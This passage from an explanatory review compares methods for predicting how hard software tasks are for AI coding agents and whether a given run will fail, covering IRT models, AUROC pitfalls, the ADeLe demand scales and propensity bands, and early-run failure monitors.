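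Ge and colleagues also trained the predictor on three benchmarks and tested it on a fourth, which is closer to what a firm with no comparable logs would face. On SWE-bench Pro, the best version reached 0.696, against a baseline of 0.571 and a ceiling of 0.913. On GSO, it reached 0.743, against a baseline of 0.637 and a ceiling of 0.912. The ratings again used reference solutions, so a firm without them would probably get lower scores. Ge and colleagues describe the results as a coarse first estimate.

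In both tests, the ratings alone did better than embeddings alone or the two combined. Embeddings may capture the wording of a particular benchmark's tasks, which doesn't help on other benchmarks, while a question such as "how hard is it to check the fix?" means much the same on all of them.

### Placing a new agent with a few tasks

Once tasks have difficulty scores, a firm can use them to measure the ability of an agent it has never run. Exam designers use a method called adaptive testing, in which a student who answers a question correctly gets a harder one next, because another easy question would reveal little. Ge and colleagues test agents in the same way. At each step they choose the task with the largest value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's estimated chance of success. This value is 0.25 for a task the agent has an even chance of solving, and 0.09 for one it should solve 90%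 of the time. After each result, they update their estimate of the agent's ability.

They also start from an informed guess at an agent's ability, by adding the abilities its model and scaffold showed in other combinations. They tested the method on 30 agents from SWE-bench Verified. Before an agent had attempted any tasks, the guess was off by 0.79 units on average. Choosing tasks at random, without an informed guess, took about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. After about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

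An error of 0.79 is still large for a single task, since it turns an even chance into a prediction of 69% or 31%. The method also requires tasks whose difficulty is already known from other agents, and a model and a scaffold that have each appeared before. If the firm considered switching scaffolds, it could use a few dozen public tasks to estimate the new agent's ability, but it would still need a difficulty estimate for each ticket in its backlog.

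In the same part of the study, Ge and colleagues used a much simpler method, predicting a new agent's results from how often other agents had solved each task. This gave an AUROC of 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly higher than they got for new tasks using the text, code, tests and solution. If the firm has tickets that closely repeat old ones, the old results may be its best guide.

### Why AUROC flatters a constant

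Krsteski and Meyer object to judging these predictors by AUROC on pooled results. Take a successful run by agent $a$ on task $t$ and a failed run by agent $a'$ on task $t'$. With predicted difficulties $\hat\beta$, the forecast ranks the two runs correctly when

$$\theta_a - \hat\beta_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat\beta_{t'}.$$

Now suppose the predictor gives every task the same difficulty. The two $\hat\beta$ terms cancel, and apart from ties,

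$$\text{AUROC} = P(\theta_a > \theta_{a'}).$$

This is the probability that the successful run came from the more capable agent. More capable agents produce more of the successes and fewer of the failures, so this probability is above 0.5 even though the predictor uses no information about the tasks.

Suppose one agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and another solves 20 of the same 100. If every task is assigned the same difficulty, the predictions differ only by agent. The stronger agent accounts for 80% of the successes and the weaker one for 80% of the failures, so a random success comes from the stronger agent and a random failure from the weaker one 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases, both come from the same agent, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80. The 0.715 mentioned earlier for a constant difficulty arises in the same way. With a single agent, every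 pair is a tie, so the AUROC is only 0.5.

When data come from several benchmarks, a predictor can also score well using only the benchmark each task comes from. When Krsteski and Meyer gave each task the average difficulty of its benchmark, the AUROC rose to 0.806 and the rank correlation with true difficulty was 0.519, although this predictor can't rank tasks within a benchmark. To prevent this, they rescale difficulty within each benchmark, so that a task counts as hard only relative to other tasks in the same benchmark.

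Ge and colleagues' main results hold despite the objection. They train and test within one benchmark at a time, and their baseline predictor uses only information about the agents. The improvement over that baseline, from an AUROC of 0.718 to 0.841, must therefore come from information about the tasks. But a firm with one agent shouldn't expect that score on its own tickets, even with reference solutions, because part of it comes from telling agents apart.

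### Seventeen benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which cover web navigation, mathematics, security and office work as well as programming. They took their features from descriptions of the task, its environment and the actions available to the agent, so their situation is closer to the firm's.

Their most distinctive feature is token entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about what comes next in a text. If a model gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, the entropy is

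$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task without attempting it. They then had a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, read the reasoning, and recorded its entropy at every token. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is close to 0 when the model is nearly sure and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The method assumes that an unusual or awkward task leads to reasoning that is harder to predict.

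The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty.

| Features | New tasks, known benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features, with entropy from five models | 0.399 | 0.225 |

The length of a task's description barely predicts its difficulty, unlike the length of the work, because a two-line ticket can take a week. Entropy was the best single kind of feature, and tracking how it changed through the text improved predictions beyond using its average alone. Embeddings lost almost all their predictive value on a new benchmark, which fits what Ge and colleagues found.

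A correlation of 0.225 is hard to picture, but Krsteski and Meyer also counted how often ridge regression put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order, using a slightly different set-up with slightly higher correlations. It ordered 68% of pairs correctly when the benchmark was known and 60% when it was new, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on new benchmarks varied widely. The correlation there averaged 0.277 with a standard deviation of 0.259, so the predicted order must have been close to worthless on some benchmarks.

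More flexible methods transferred less well to new benchmarks. A random forest, which can learn complicated combinations of features, had the highest correlation on known benchmarks (0.475) but only 0.130 on new ones. Plain linear regression was best on new benchmarks, at 0.295. Measuring entropy with more models improved the results on known benchmarks but did not reliably improve them on new ones. Krsteski and Meyer suspect that the predictors pick up each benchmark's phrasing and formatting.

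The firm's own 2,000 logs are therefore more useful than a predictor trained on public benchmarks, provided the tasks in its backlog resemble the logged ones, as the bug fixes probably do. If the firm has logged only a few database migrations, it should treat the predicted difficulty of new ones as little better than a guess.

### Large errors as a sign of a broken task

A predictor's mistakes may be useful too. Krsteski and Meyer subtract the predicted difficulty from the difficulty that agents' results imply:

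$$r_t = z(\beta_t) - \hat z_t.$$

Here $z$ means that difficulty has been rescaled within the benchmark, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation harder. A large positive $r_t$ means agents found the task much harder than it looked, perhaps because the tests are wrong or the ticket omits something essential. A large negative $r_t$ means they found it surprisingly easy, perhaps because the models had memorised the answer.

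They illustrate this with two tasks from Django that also appear in OpenAI's audit. The audit flagged one because its description lacks necessary information. Agents solved it in 9% of attempts, and its $r_t$ was 1.46 − 0.05 = +1.41. The audit discussed the other as an example of contamination, meaning models had probably seen it in training. Agents solved it in 71.8% of attempts, and its $r_t$ was −0.51 − 0.05 = −0.56.

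Both signs are as expected, but the predictor contributed almost nothing to either result. It gave both tasks a difficulty of 0.05, which is about average. The difference between them comes entirely from the agents' success rates, so ranking tasks by success rate would have separated them just as well. Two examples also can't show how many sound tasks would have equally large errors. There should be many, since the predictor's rank correlation is only 0.399 and it misses most of what makes tasks hard.

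The method could still help the firm decide which old failures to inspect first. If the agent repeatedly failed a ticket that looked routine, an engineer should check the tests before adding the failure to any catalogue. But this works only after the agent has attempted the ticket, so it can't identify broken tickets still in the backlog.

### Whether failure patterns add accuracy

Many of the ratings that Ge and colleagues use resemble the conditions behind familiar failure patterns. The table pairs some of these ratings with the patterns. The pairings are a matter of interpretation, and nobody designed the ratings for this purpose.

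| Failure pattern | Closest rating |
|---|---|
| Checking incorrectly | How hard a fix is to verify |
| Treating a symptom instead of its cause | How complex the debugging will be |
| Forgetting other code that relies on a function | How much of the code may be involved |
| Failing to ask for clarification | How complete the description is |
| Losing an instruction stated once | None |

A predicted difficulty shows the firm which ticket to worry about, but not what will go wrong. A ticket with a vague description can be as hard as one with a bug that is difficult to reproduce, but the firm would need to prepare them differently. Unlike embeddings and entropy, a pattern suggests a repair, such as moving the constraint, but by itself it covers only some of the failures.

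The ways models fail also seem to change faster than the link between task length and difficulty. Kwa and colleagues classified a sample of failed runs from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the newer o1, by type of failure. GPT-4 repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 runs, and o1 in only 2 of 32. GPT-4 gave up too early in 8 runs, and o1 in 16. Long tasks were harder for both models. The samples are small, and o1 failed on harder tasks, but a catalogue of GPT-4's errors would have described o1's badly.

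Neither Ge and colleagues nor Krsteski and Meyer tested whether adding features from a failure catalogue improves a prediction that already uses length and general ratings. The closest evidence comes from Kwa and colleagues, who scored METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, so features that a person can name do carry information about difficulty beyond length. But the researchers chose these factors to capture how real work differs from benchmark tasks, not from a count of recorded errors. They also report that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to look for information, which comes closer to linking a failure pattern to a feature of tasks.

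The firm can run the missing comparison itself. Suppose its engineers estimate how long each of the 1,000 labelled tickets would take a newcomer to the code, and call a ticket long if the answer is more than two hours. (The figures are invented.)

| Ticket | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, late constraint | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Long, no late constraint | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Short, late constraint | 150 | 65 | 43% |
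| Short, no late constraint | 600 | 115 | 19% |

Late constraints are more common in long tickets, but length doesn't explain the whole difference in failure rates. Tickets with a late constraint have 20 more failures per hundred than those without one among long tickets, and 24 more among short ones. On these runs, a forecast from length alone has an AUROC of 0.61, and one that uses both features has 0.67. If tickets of similar length had failed at the same rate with or without a late constraint, the pattern would still have accurately described how the agent fails, but it wouldn't have improved the forecast. As before, the engineers would have to confirm the improvement on tickets that weren't used to find the pattern.

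## Task difficulty as a profile of demands

A single difficulty number assumes that all agents find the same tasks hard. Suppose the firm is comparing two agents on four tickets. It scores each ticket from 0 to 5 on two demands, logical reasoning and specialist knowledge. Agent A has an ability of 4 in reasoning and 2 in knowledge, and agent B has the reverse. To keep things simple, an agent completes a ticket only if neither demand exceeds its ability. (The figures are invented.)

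| Ticket | Reasoning | Knowledge | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error message | 1 | 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Fix a scheduling bug | 3 | 1 | succeeds | fails |
| Apply a new tax rule | 1 | 3 | fails | succeeds |
| Rebuild the payroll calculation | 3 | 3 | fails | fails |

Each agent completes two tickets, so a single scale would give them the same ability. But the tax rule is harder than the scheduling bug for A and easier for B, so no single ordering fits both agents. The Rasch model would give these two tickets the same difficulty and each agent a 50% chance on both, although the outcomes are certain. If the firm measured the two demands separately, it could send each ticket to the agent that can complete it.

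The example assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, but sometimes it can. A supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes, for instance, that someone can recognise a person by face or by voice. Similarly, an agent that can search the tax authority's website may not need to know the rule.

### How ADeLe scores a task

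ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, extends this idea to 18 demands. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. Their rubric for each demand defines it and describes each level from 0 to "5 and above", with three example questions per level.

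Eleven of ADeLe's 18 demands are general capabilities, such as verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information. Five are knowledge of broad fields, such as the natural sciences. The other two are how unusual a task is and its volume, which depends on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. METR uses that time as its whole measure of difficulty, but only one of ADeLe's scales is based on it. The researchers also record the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

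The scale for logical reasoning, for instance, measures how much a task requires someone to "match and apply rules, procedures, algorithms or systematic steps to premises". The following question might score 4 on it, a level labelled "High" on every scale: if all A are B, some B are C, no C is D and every D is E, what follows about A and E? The correct answer is that nothing follows. The same question might score 0 for understanding other people's minds.

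Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to be about equally demanding on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

They then assembled 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, including law exams, chemistry problems, olympiad mathematics and medical calculations. They started with 21,996 items and removed those that seemed ambiguous, wrongly answered or hard to grade, which left 16,108. GPT-4o rated every item on every rubric, producing 289,944 ratings.

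The table compares a typical item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the abilities of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B.

| Demand | Item's level | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 4.3 |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | 4.2 |

The model's abilities are far above the demands of GSM8K, and it solves 90.5% of the problems. It solves only 13.3% of OlymMATH Hard, where typical items score around 4, and 5 on some scales. Its results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, show why more than one scale is useful. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH, but the model scores slightly lower on GPQA (59.1% compared with 61.8%). Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPQA's high demands for scientific knowledge. If they are right, a model that knew more science but reasoned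 no better would improve mainly on GPQA.

### Reading an ability from a curve

The abilities in the table come from the model's own results. To measure a model's knowledge of natural sciences, for example, the researchers group items by their level on that demand. They exclude any item with a higher level on another demand, because the model might fail it for a different reason. They then plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling curve:

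$$P(\text{success at level } l) = \sigma\big(s(\theta_k - l)\big).$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the model's ability on demand $k$, and $s$ is how steeply success falls as the demand rises. Ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 should get about half of the level 4 items right.

Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 items, of which it answered 62% correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would lower its accuracy to below 40%. Its ability would remain 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change.

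The curve has the same shape as in the Rasch model, but the demand levels come from the rubrics, not from other agents' results. The firm has logs from only one agent, so it couldn't separate ability from difficulty from those logs alone. By rating its tickets on the rubrics, it could estimate that agent's abilities without running any others.

Estimates of high ability are less certain because the battery has few items at level 5. The researchers also add an artificial point to each curve, with no success at level 20, and give it half the total weight. An estimate above 5 therefore depends heavily on an assumption about items that the battery doesn't contain.

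The profiles suggest that real models can differ in the way agents A and B do. Among the models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were stronger at logic, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information. A large conventional model and a small reasoning model could therefore have similar average scores but fail on different tasks.

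### How well demand levels predict success

For their main predictor, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest for each model on 19 numbers per item, which are the 18 demand levels and the chance that a guess would be wrong. This predictor doesn't use the ability profile. A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees, each of which sorts items by a series of tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is at least 3.

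They compared this with two predictors that use the wording of the question. One is a random forest trained on the average of the embeddings of the question's words. The other is LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the text.

The predictors had to forecast the results of 15 models:

- six from OpenAI (Babbage-002, Davinci-002, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1);
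- five from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters;
- four small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. The table gives averages from the preprint, weighted towards the more accurate models. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates across ten bands of predictions, so 0.011 is about one percentage point.

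| Predictor | Measure | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Embeddings | AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| | Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned model | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked items as well as the demand levels did, though its probabilities were less accurate. The demand levels had a clear advantage on new benchmarks, where embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. Ge and colleagues' ratings had a similar advantage on coding tasks.

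Each AUROC is computed for one model, so it can reflect only differences between items, including those between easy and hard benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of the date arithmetic items correctly, but only 27.2% of the chemistry items from ChemLLMBench. Its accuracy on each benchmark and the item counts on the project page, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, imply that a forecast giving every item its benchmark's average accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.81. Forecasts from the demand levels had an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, so on familiar tasks they improved on the benchmark averages by only about 0.07.

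New benchmarks are a better test, since a predictor can't have learned their averages. On these, the demand levels still gave an AUROC of 0.826 for GPT-4o, but the AUROC for o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such drops occur because their 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and because the battery has too few items hard enough to challenge the best models. If the firm's agent uses a reasoning model, the o1 figure is more relevant.

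Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This seems to misinterpret the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks, which were 0.882 and 0.870. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are correct, and the AUROCs on new benchmarks were lower, at 0.826 and 0.818.

### How far to trust the levels

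GPT-4o assigned the levels, so they might reflect its quirks instead of what the items require. To check, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three rating each item, and settled large disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on the $r_{WG}$ index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Zhou and colleagues also report that ratings from another model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed almost as well with people's ratings and predicted success about as accurately.

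That index is lenient, though. Under its usual formula, two raters who differ by one level on a six-level scale still score about 0.83, so the average leaves room for many one-level errors. The human raters had also helped develop the method. The accuracy of the predictions is stronger evidence for the ratings, because careless ratings would not predict a model's successes on benchmarks that were not used to train the predictor.

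The scales also overlap. Items that demand a lot of abstraction tend to demand a lot of logical reasoning too, with a correlation above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues reply that two demands are distinct if someone could write a task that needs one and not the other, even if current benchmarks rarely do. That is a reasonable defence of the definitions, but if two demands are nearly always high together, a model's results still can't show which ability fell short. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that their method of estimating abilities depends on these correlations, and may be poorly calibrated when items mix many demands.

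Overlap between demands does less harm to a forecast, because either demand can substitute for the other. The preprint reports that six of the scales alone gave comparably good predictions, but the *Nature* version reports that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. A firm could find out how many scales it needs for its own tickets by starting with a few and adding others only if they improve the forecast.

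A given level may not be equally demanding on every scale. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ADeLe, point out in a follow-up, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, that nobody had calibrated the levels against human results. They collected questions with known success rates from school assessments and other tests, then asked a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. On the recalibrated scales, current AI is stronger in knowledge than in other abilities, relative to people. The new levels still depend partly on a language model's judgement. Recalibration matters for comparing one ability with another, but it hardly affects a random forest, which uses only the order of the levels on each scale.

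### Failure patterns as unmet demands

ADeLe describes some failure patterns precisely, as cases where a task demands more of one ability than the agent has. In the preprint's simplest example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task demands level 4 in the second ability, where the system has only level 2, and its greater strength in the third ability doesn't make up for that.

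The table suggests which demands might lie behind some familiar patterns. The pairings are a matter of interpretation.

| Failure pattern | Demand that may exceed the ability |
|---|---|
| Losing an instruction stated once | Attention and scan |
| Misjudging whether a rule allows an action | Logical reasoning |
| Inventing a missing detail | Calibrating knowns and unknowns |
| Withholding information from another agent | Mind modelling and social cognition |
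| Stopping too early | None |
| Skipping a check | None |

The firm can test such a pairing. If its agent loses instructions because finding them in a mass of text exceeds its ability, the error should be rare on tickets with a low attention level and become steadily more common as the level rises. The firm already has a hint of this, since its agent forgot constraints far more often on tickets where one came late. The pairing is less clear for withholding information, because an agent may misjudge what its partner knows, or it may judge correctly and still not pass the information on.

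Stopping too early doesn't fit this form. An agent that updates the website and then declares the job done may also be able to update the mobile app. The firm could check by telling it to carry on. If it then finishes, it already had the ability. The same goes for an agent that skips a test it could easily have run.

A predictor based on demands might still catch some of these failures, because long tasks give an agent more chances to stop. But it wouldn't show that a reminder to continue might be enough to fix them.

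Such patterns are more visible in agents than in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, which answered each question in a single reply, without tools or feedback. The study also excluded tasks that needed long answers or had several valid ones, because a language model could not grade them reliably. Those exclusions would rule out most of the firm's backlog. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the work to agents, which would require new scales and perhaps better automatic grading.

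The firm should therefore treat ADeLe's accuracy figures as results about question answering. It could measure the method's accuracy on its own work by rating the 1,000 labelled tickets, training a random forest on most of them and testing it on the rest. Training takes seconds on an ordinary laptop. Rating 1,000 tickets on all 18 scales would take 18,000 requests to a language model, or 6,000 with six scales.

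### Tendencies with an ideal band

In these models, more ability never lowers an agent's chance of success. More of a tendency such as persistence can lower it. An agent with too little persistence stops before the job is done, while one with too much may keep changing code that already works.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and extend the usual formula to cover them. Each task has an ideal band that runs from $b_l$ to $b_u$. An agent whose tendency has strength $\theta$ succeeds with probability

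$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

The first logistic factor is small when the agent has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. The slope $a$ is steeper for narrow bands, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak is 1. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the IRT model with a discrimination parameter for each task, so ability is a special case.

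Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A reckless system would take the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one would take the certain $10. On a scale of risk aversion, they put the ideal band between −3 and 1. With a base slope of 1, the formula gives a system at −1, the middle of the band, a 100% chance of choosing well. The chance falls to about 54% at 1, the upper edge of the band, and to about 4% at 3.

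Whether a tendency causes failure also depends on the task. Suppose a system slightly prefers red to blue and has to choose the pot with more money. It will probably choose a blue pot with $200 over a red pot with $100. If the blue pot holds only $101, the preference can make it choose the red one.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics for four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to estimate the ideal range of each tendency for each question. The researchers then steered models from six families towards either end of each scale. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

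This is good evidence that tendencies can decide whether a model succeeds, but the researchers designed the experiment to make them matter. Other factors usually outweigh tendencies in ordinary datasets, so they wrote easy multiple-choice questions that models would rarely get wrong for lack of ability. Tendencies might improve a forecast much less on real tickets.

None of the four scales measures persistence or willingness to check, so the firm would have to write its own. On a persistence scale, the band for correcting an error message would start low, since the agent can safely stop after one small change, and the band for an upgrade across several apps would start much higher. An agent with moderate persistence would be likely to finish the correction but abandon the upgrade, even if it were able to do both. The firm would also need to measure persistence again whenever it changed models,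 because tendencies can shift between versions.

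## A hard task and a failing run are different predictions

The estimates so far are made before the agent starts on a ticket, so every run of that ticket gets the same risk. Once a run is under way, the firm may want to know whether that run will fail. Researchers have built many predictors that estimate this from a partial run, often with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, but a predictor can score that well just by identifying hard tasks.

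A predictor that uses only the task's identity can do well across tasks without distinguishing between runs of the same task. The agent solved one of the two Django tasks from the first section in nine out of ten runs and the other in only one, so such a predictor gives their runs failure risks of 0.1 and 0.9. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.900. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, no better than chance, because all ten runs have the same score.

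### Where a pooled AUROC comes from

The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 82 of these pairs, the two runs come from different tasks, and the predictor orders 81 of them correctly. The other 18 pairs compare runs of the same task and are all ties. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the total is 90 out of 100.

Any AUROC calculated over many tasks, known as a pooled AUROC, splits in the same way:

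$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC for pairs with the same agent and task, $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC for all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs in the first group. With two tasks, $w$ is 0.18. With 500 equally hard tasks, it would be about 0.002, because each failed run could be paired with successes on its own task or on 499 others. In practice it is even lower, because tasks that an agent always solves or always fails add many cross-task pairs but no same-task pairs. More attempts at each task barely change $w$, because they add both kinds of pair in about the same proportion.

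Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated $w$ for public collections in which agents had attempted tasks repeatedly.

| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 3 from the Llama 3 family | 3,591 | 80,036 |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 | 134 | 6,834 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,000 |

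LiveClawBench covers ten kinds of work, and the other collections consist of programming tasks. The largest reported value of $w$ for these collections is 0.068%, so more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks or different models. At that value, a predictor that perfectly separated the good and bad runs of each task, but had no information about which tasks were hard, would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.5003.

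Differences between models explain little of this. On LiveClawBench, a task's type and difficulty tier alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while the model's identity alone gave 0.568. The problem also occurs outside programming. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a score based on each task's failure rate could reach 0.941 to 0.976, depending on the area of work.

The same caution applies to failure patterns. Incorrect checking was far more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed IT investigations than in its successful ones, but those runs covered 35 different incidents. Part of the gap may exist because some incidents are both hard to check and hard to solve. If so, the pattern could still help with forecasts made before a run, which rely on differences between tasks, but it would be a poor reason to stop a run in which the agent had just checked something badly.

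### Predicting the outcome of a run in progress

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how well the early turns of a run predict whether it will fail. They trained predictors on features of those turns, such as error messages, repetition and the variety of tools used. The table shows the results for the SWE-agent collection. The last row is a task-only predictor, which gives each run the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at that task.

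| What the predictor knows | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Other attempts at the task, but not this run | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The task-only predictor has by far the highest pooled score, although it can't distinguish one attempt from another. It needs earlier attempts, so the firm couldn't build it for an untried ticket. A simpler predictor that used only the issue text and repository name reached a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on this collection.

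On SWE-rebench, partial runs were even less informative. Within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two turns to twenty, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt the monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces* and closely matched its published pooled AUROC on complete SWE-agent runs. After one turn, the rebuilt monitor's within-task AUROC was 0.507.

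A model's internal state may contain information about the outcome that the text of a run doesn't show. To test this, they trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict the outcome from the numbers inside the model. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, they had enough data to detect an AUROC of about 0.554, so a strong early signal is unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. The probes did identify the repository almost perfectly, which is the kind of information that raises a pooled score.

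Whether a run will fail becomes easier to predict as the run continues. Some of the rise in the table could occur because only longer runs reach the later turns, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed group of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

Weaker agents' failures are also easier to spot. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.662. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. A weak agent may loop or hit obvious errors, while a strong one may carry out a wrong plan smoothly until the final tests. The per-model figures are rough because this collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. The models also differ in more than capability, so the correlation doesn't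 show that capability caused the drop.

The firm should also check when a predictor makes its forecast. A predictor tested a quarter of the way through each run can use the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working. The rebuilt monitor scored 0.630 when tested this way, but 0.566 when it forecast after a fixed number of turns.

### The same confusion in reasoning problems

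Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same confusion in research on language models that reason through mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had reported that a model's internal state predicts whether its answer will be correct, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, sometimes from the first four tokens. Bulut scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 attempts by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses neither the question nor the reasoning, yet it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.873.

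Bulut then rebuilt one of the published probes on 128 problems with 256 attempts each. The probe read the model's state after four tokens and had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it did no better than chance at any of the ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by 32 tokens, which suggests that the probe was reading traces of the question that faded as the model wrote.

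A probe that Bulut trained to compare attempts at the same problem did detect some signal about individual attempts, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. The signal was concentrated in three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. A monitor might catch that kind of failure early, but most failures occurred on harder problems without this sign.

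Two other studies support Bulut's main result. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests whether a model's certainty about its next token predicts correct answers. One certainty measure ordered 80.1% of pairs of answers correctly when the questions differed, but 58.3% when the question was the same. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) also found that its predictors performed much worse when comparing attempts at the same question.

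### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

A firm with a limited budget could use a forecast to choose which tasks to attempt first, or to stop runs that look likely to fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two uses by replaying recorded runs. Each time a policy chose a task, they drew one of the recorded attempts at random, subtracted its tokens from the budget and noted whether it had succeeded. They counted how many different tasks each policy solved before the budget ran out.

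One policy took the tasks in turn. Another ranked them by how often a different model had solved them, divided by the average number of tokens they used. A third started from the other model's results and updated its estimated success rates after each attempt. For example, a task that the other model had solved in nine of ten attempts started at 10/12, or 83%. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a budget of two million tokens.

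| How the policy chose tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| In turn | 53.0 |
| Fixed ranking from the other model's results | 166.6 |
| Ranking updated after each attempt | 162.0 |
| Ranking from Qwen's own true success rates | 172.9 |

Across the settings tested, following the fixed ranking solved up to about 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. The borrowed difficulties worked well because the two models tended to succeed on the same tasks. On SWE-rebench, where the borrowed results came from the weaker Llama models, the updating policy solved fewer tasks when it started from those results (46.1) than when it started with no information (52.5).

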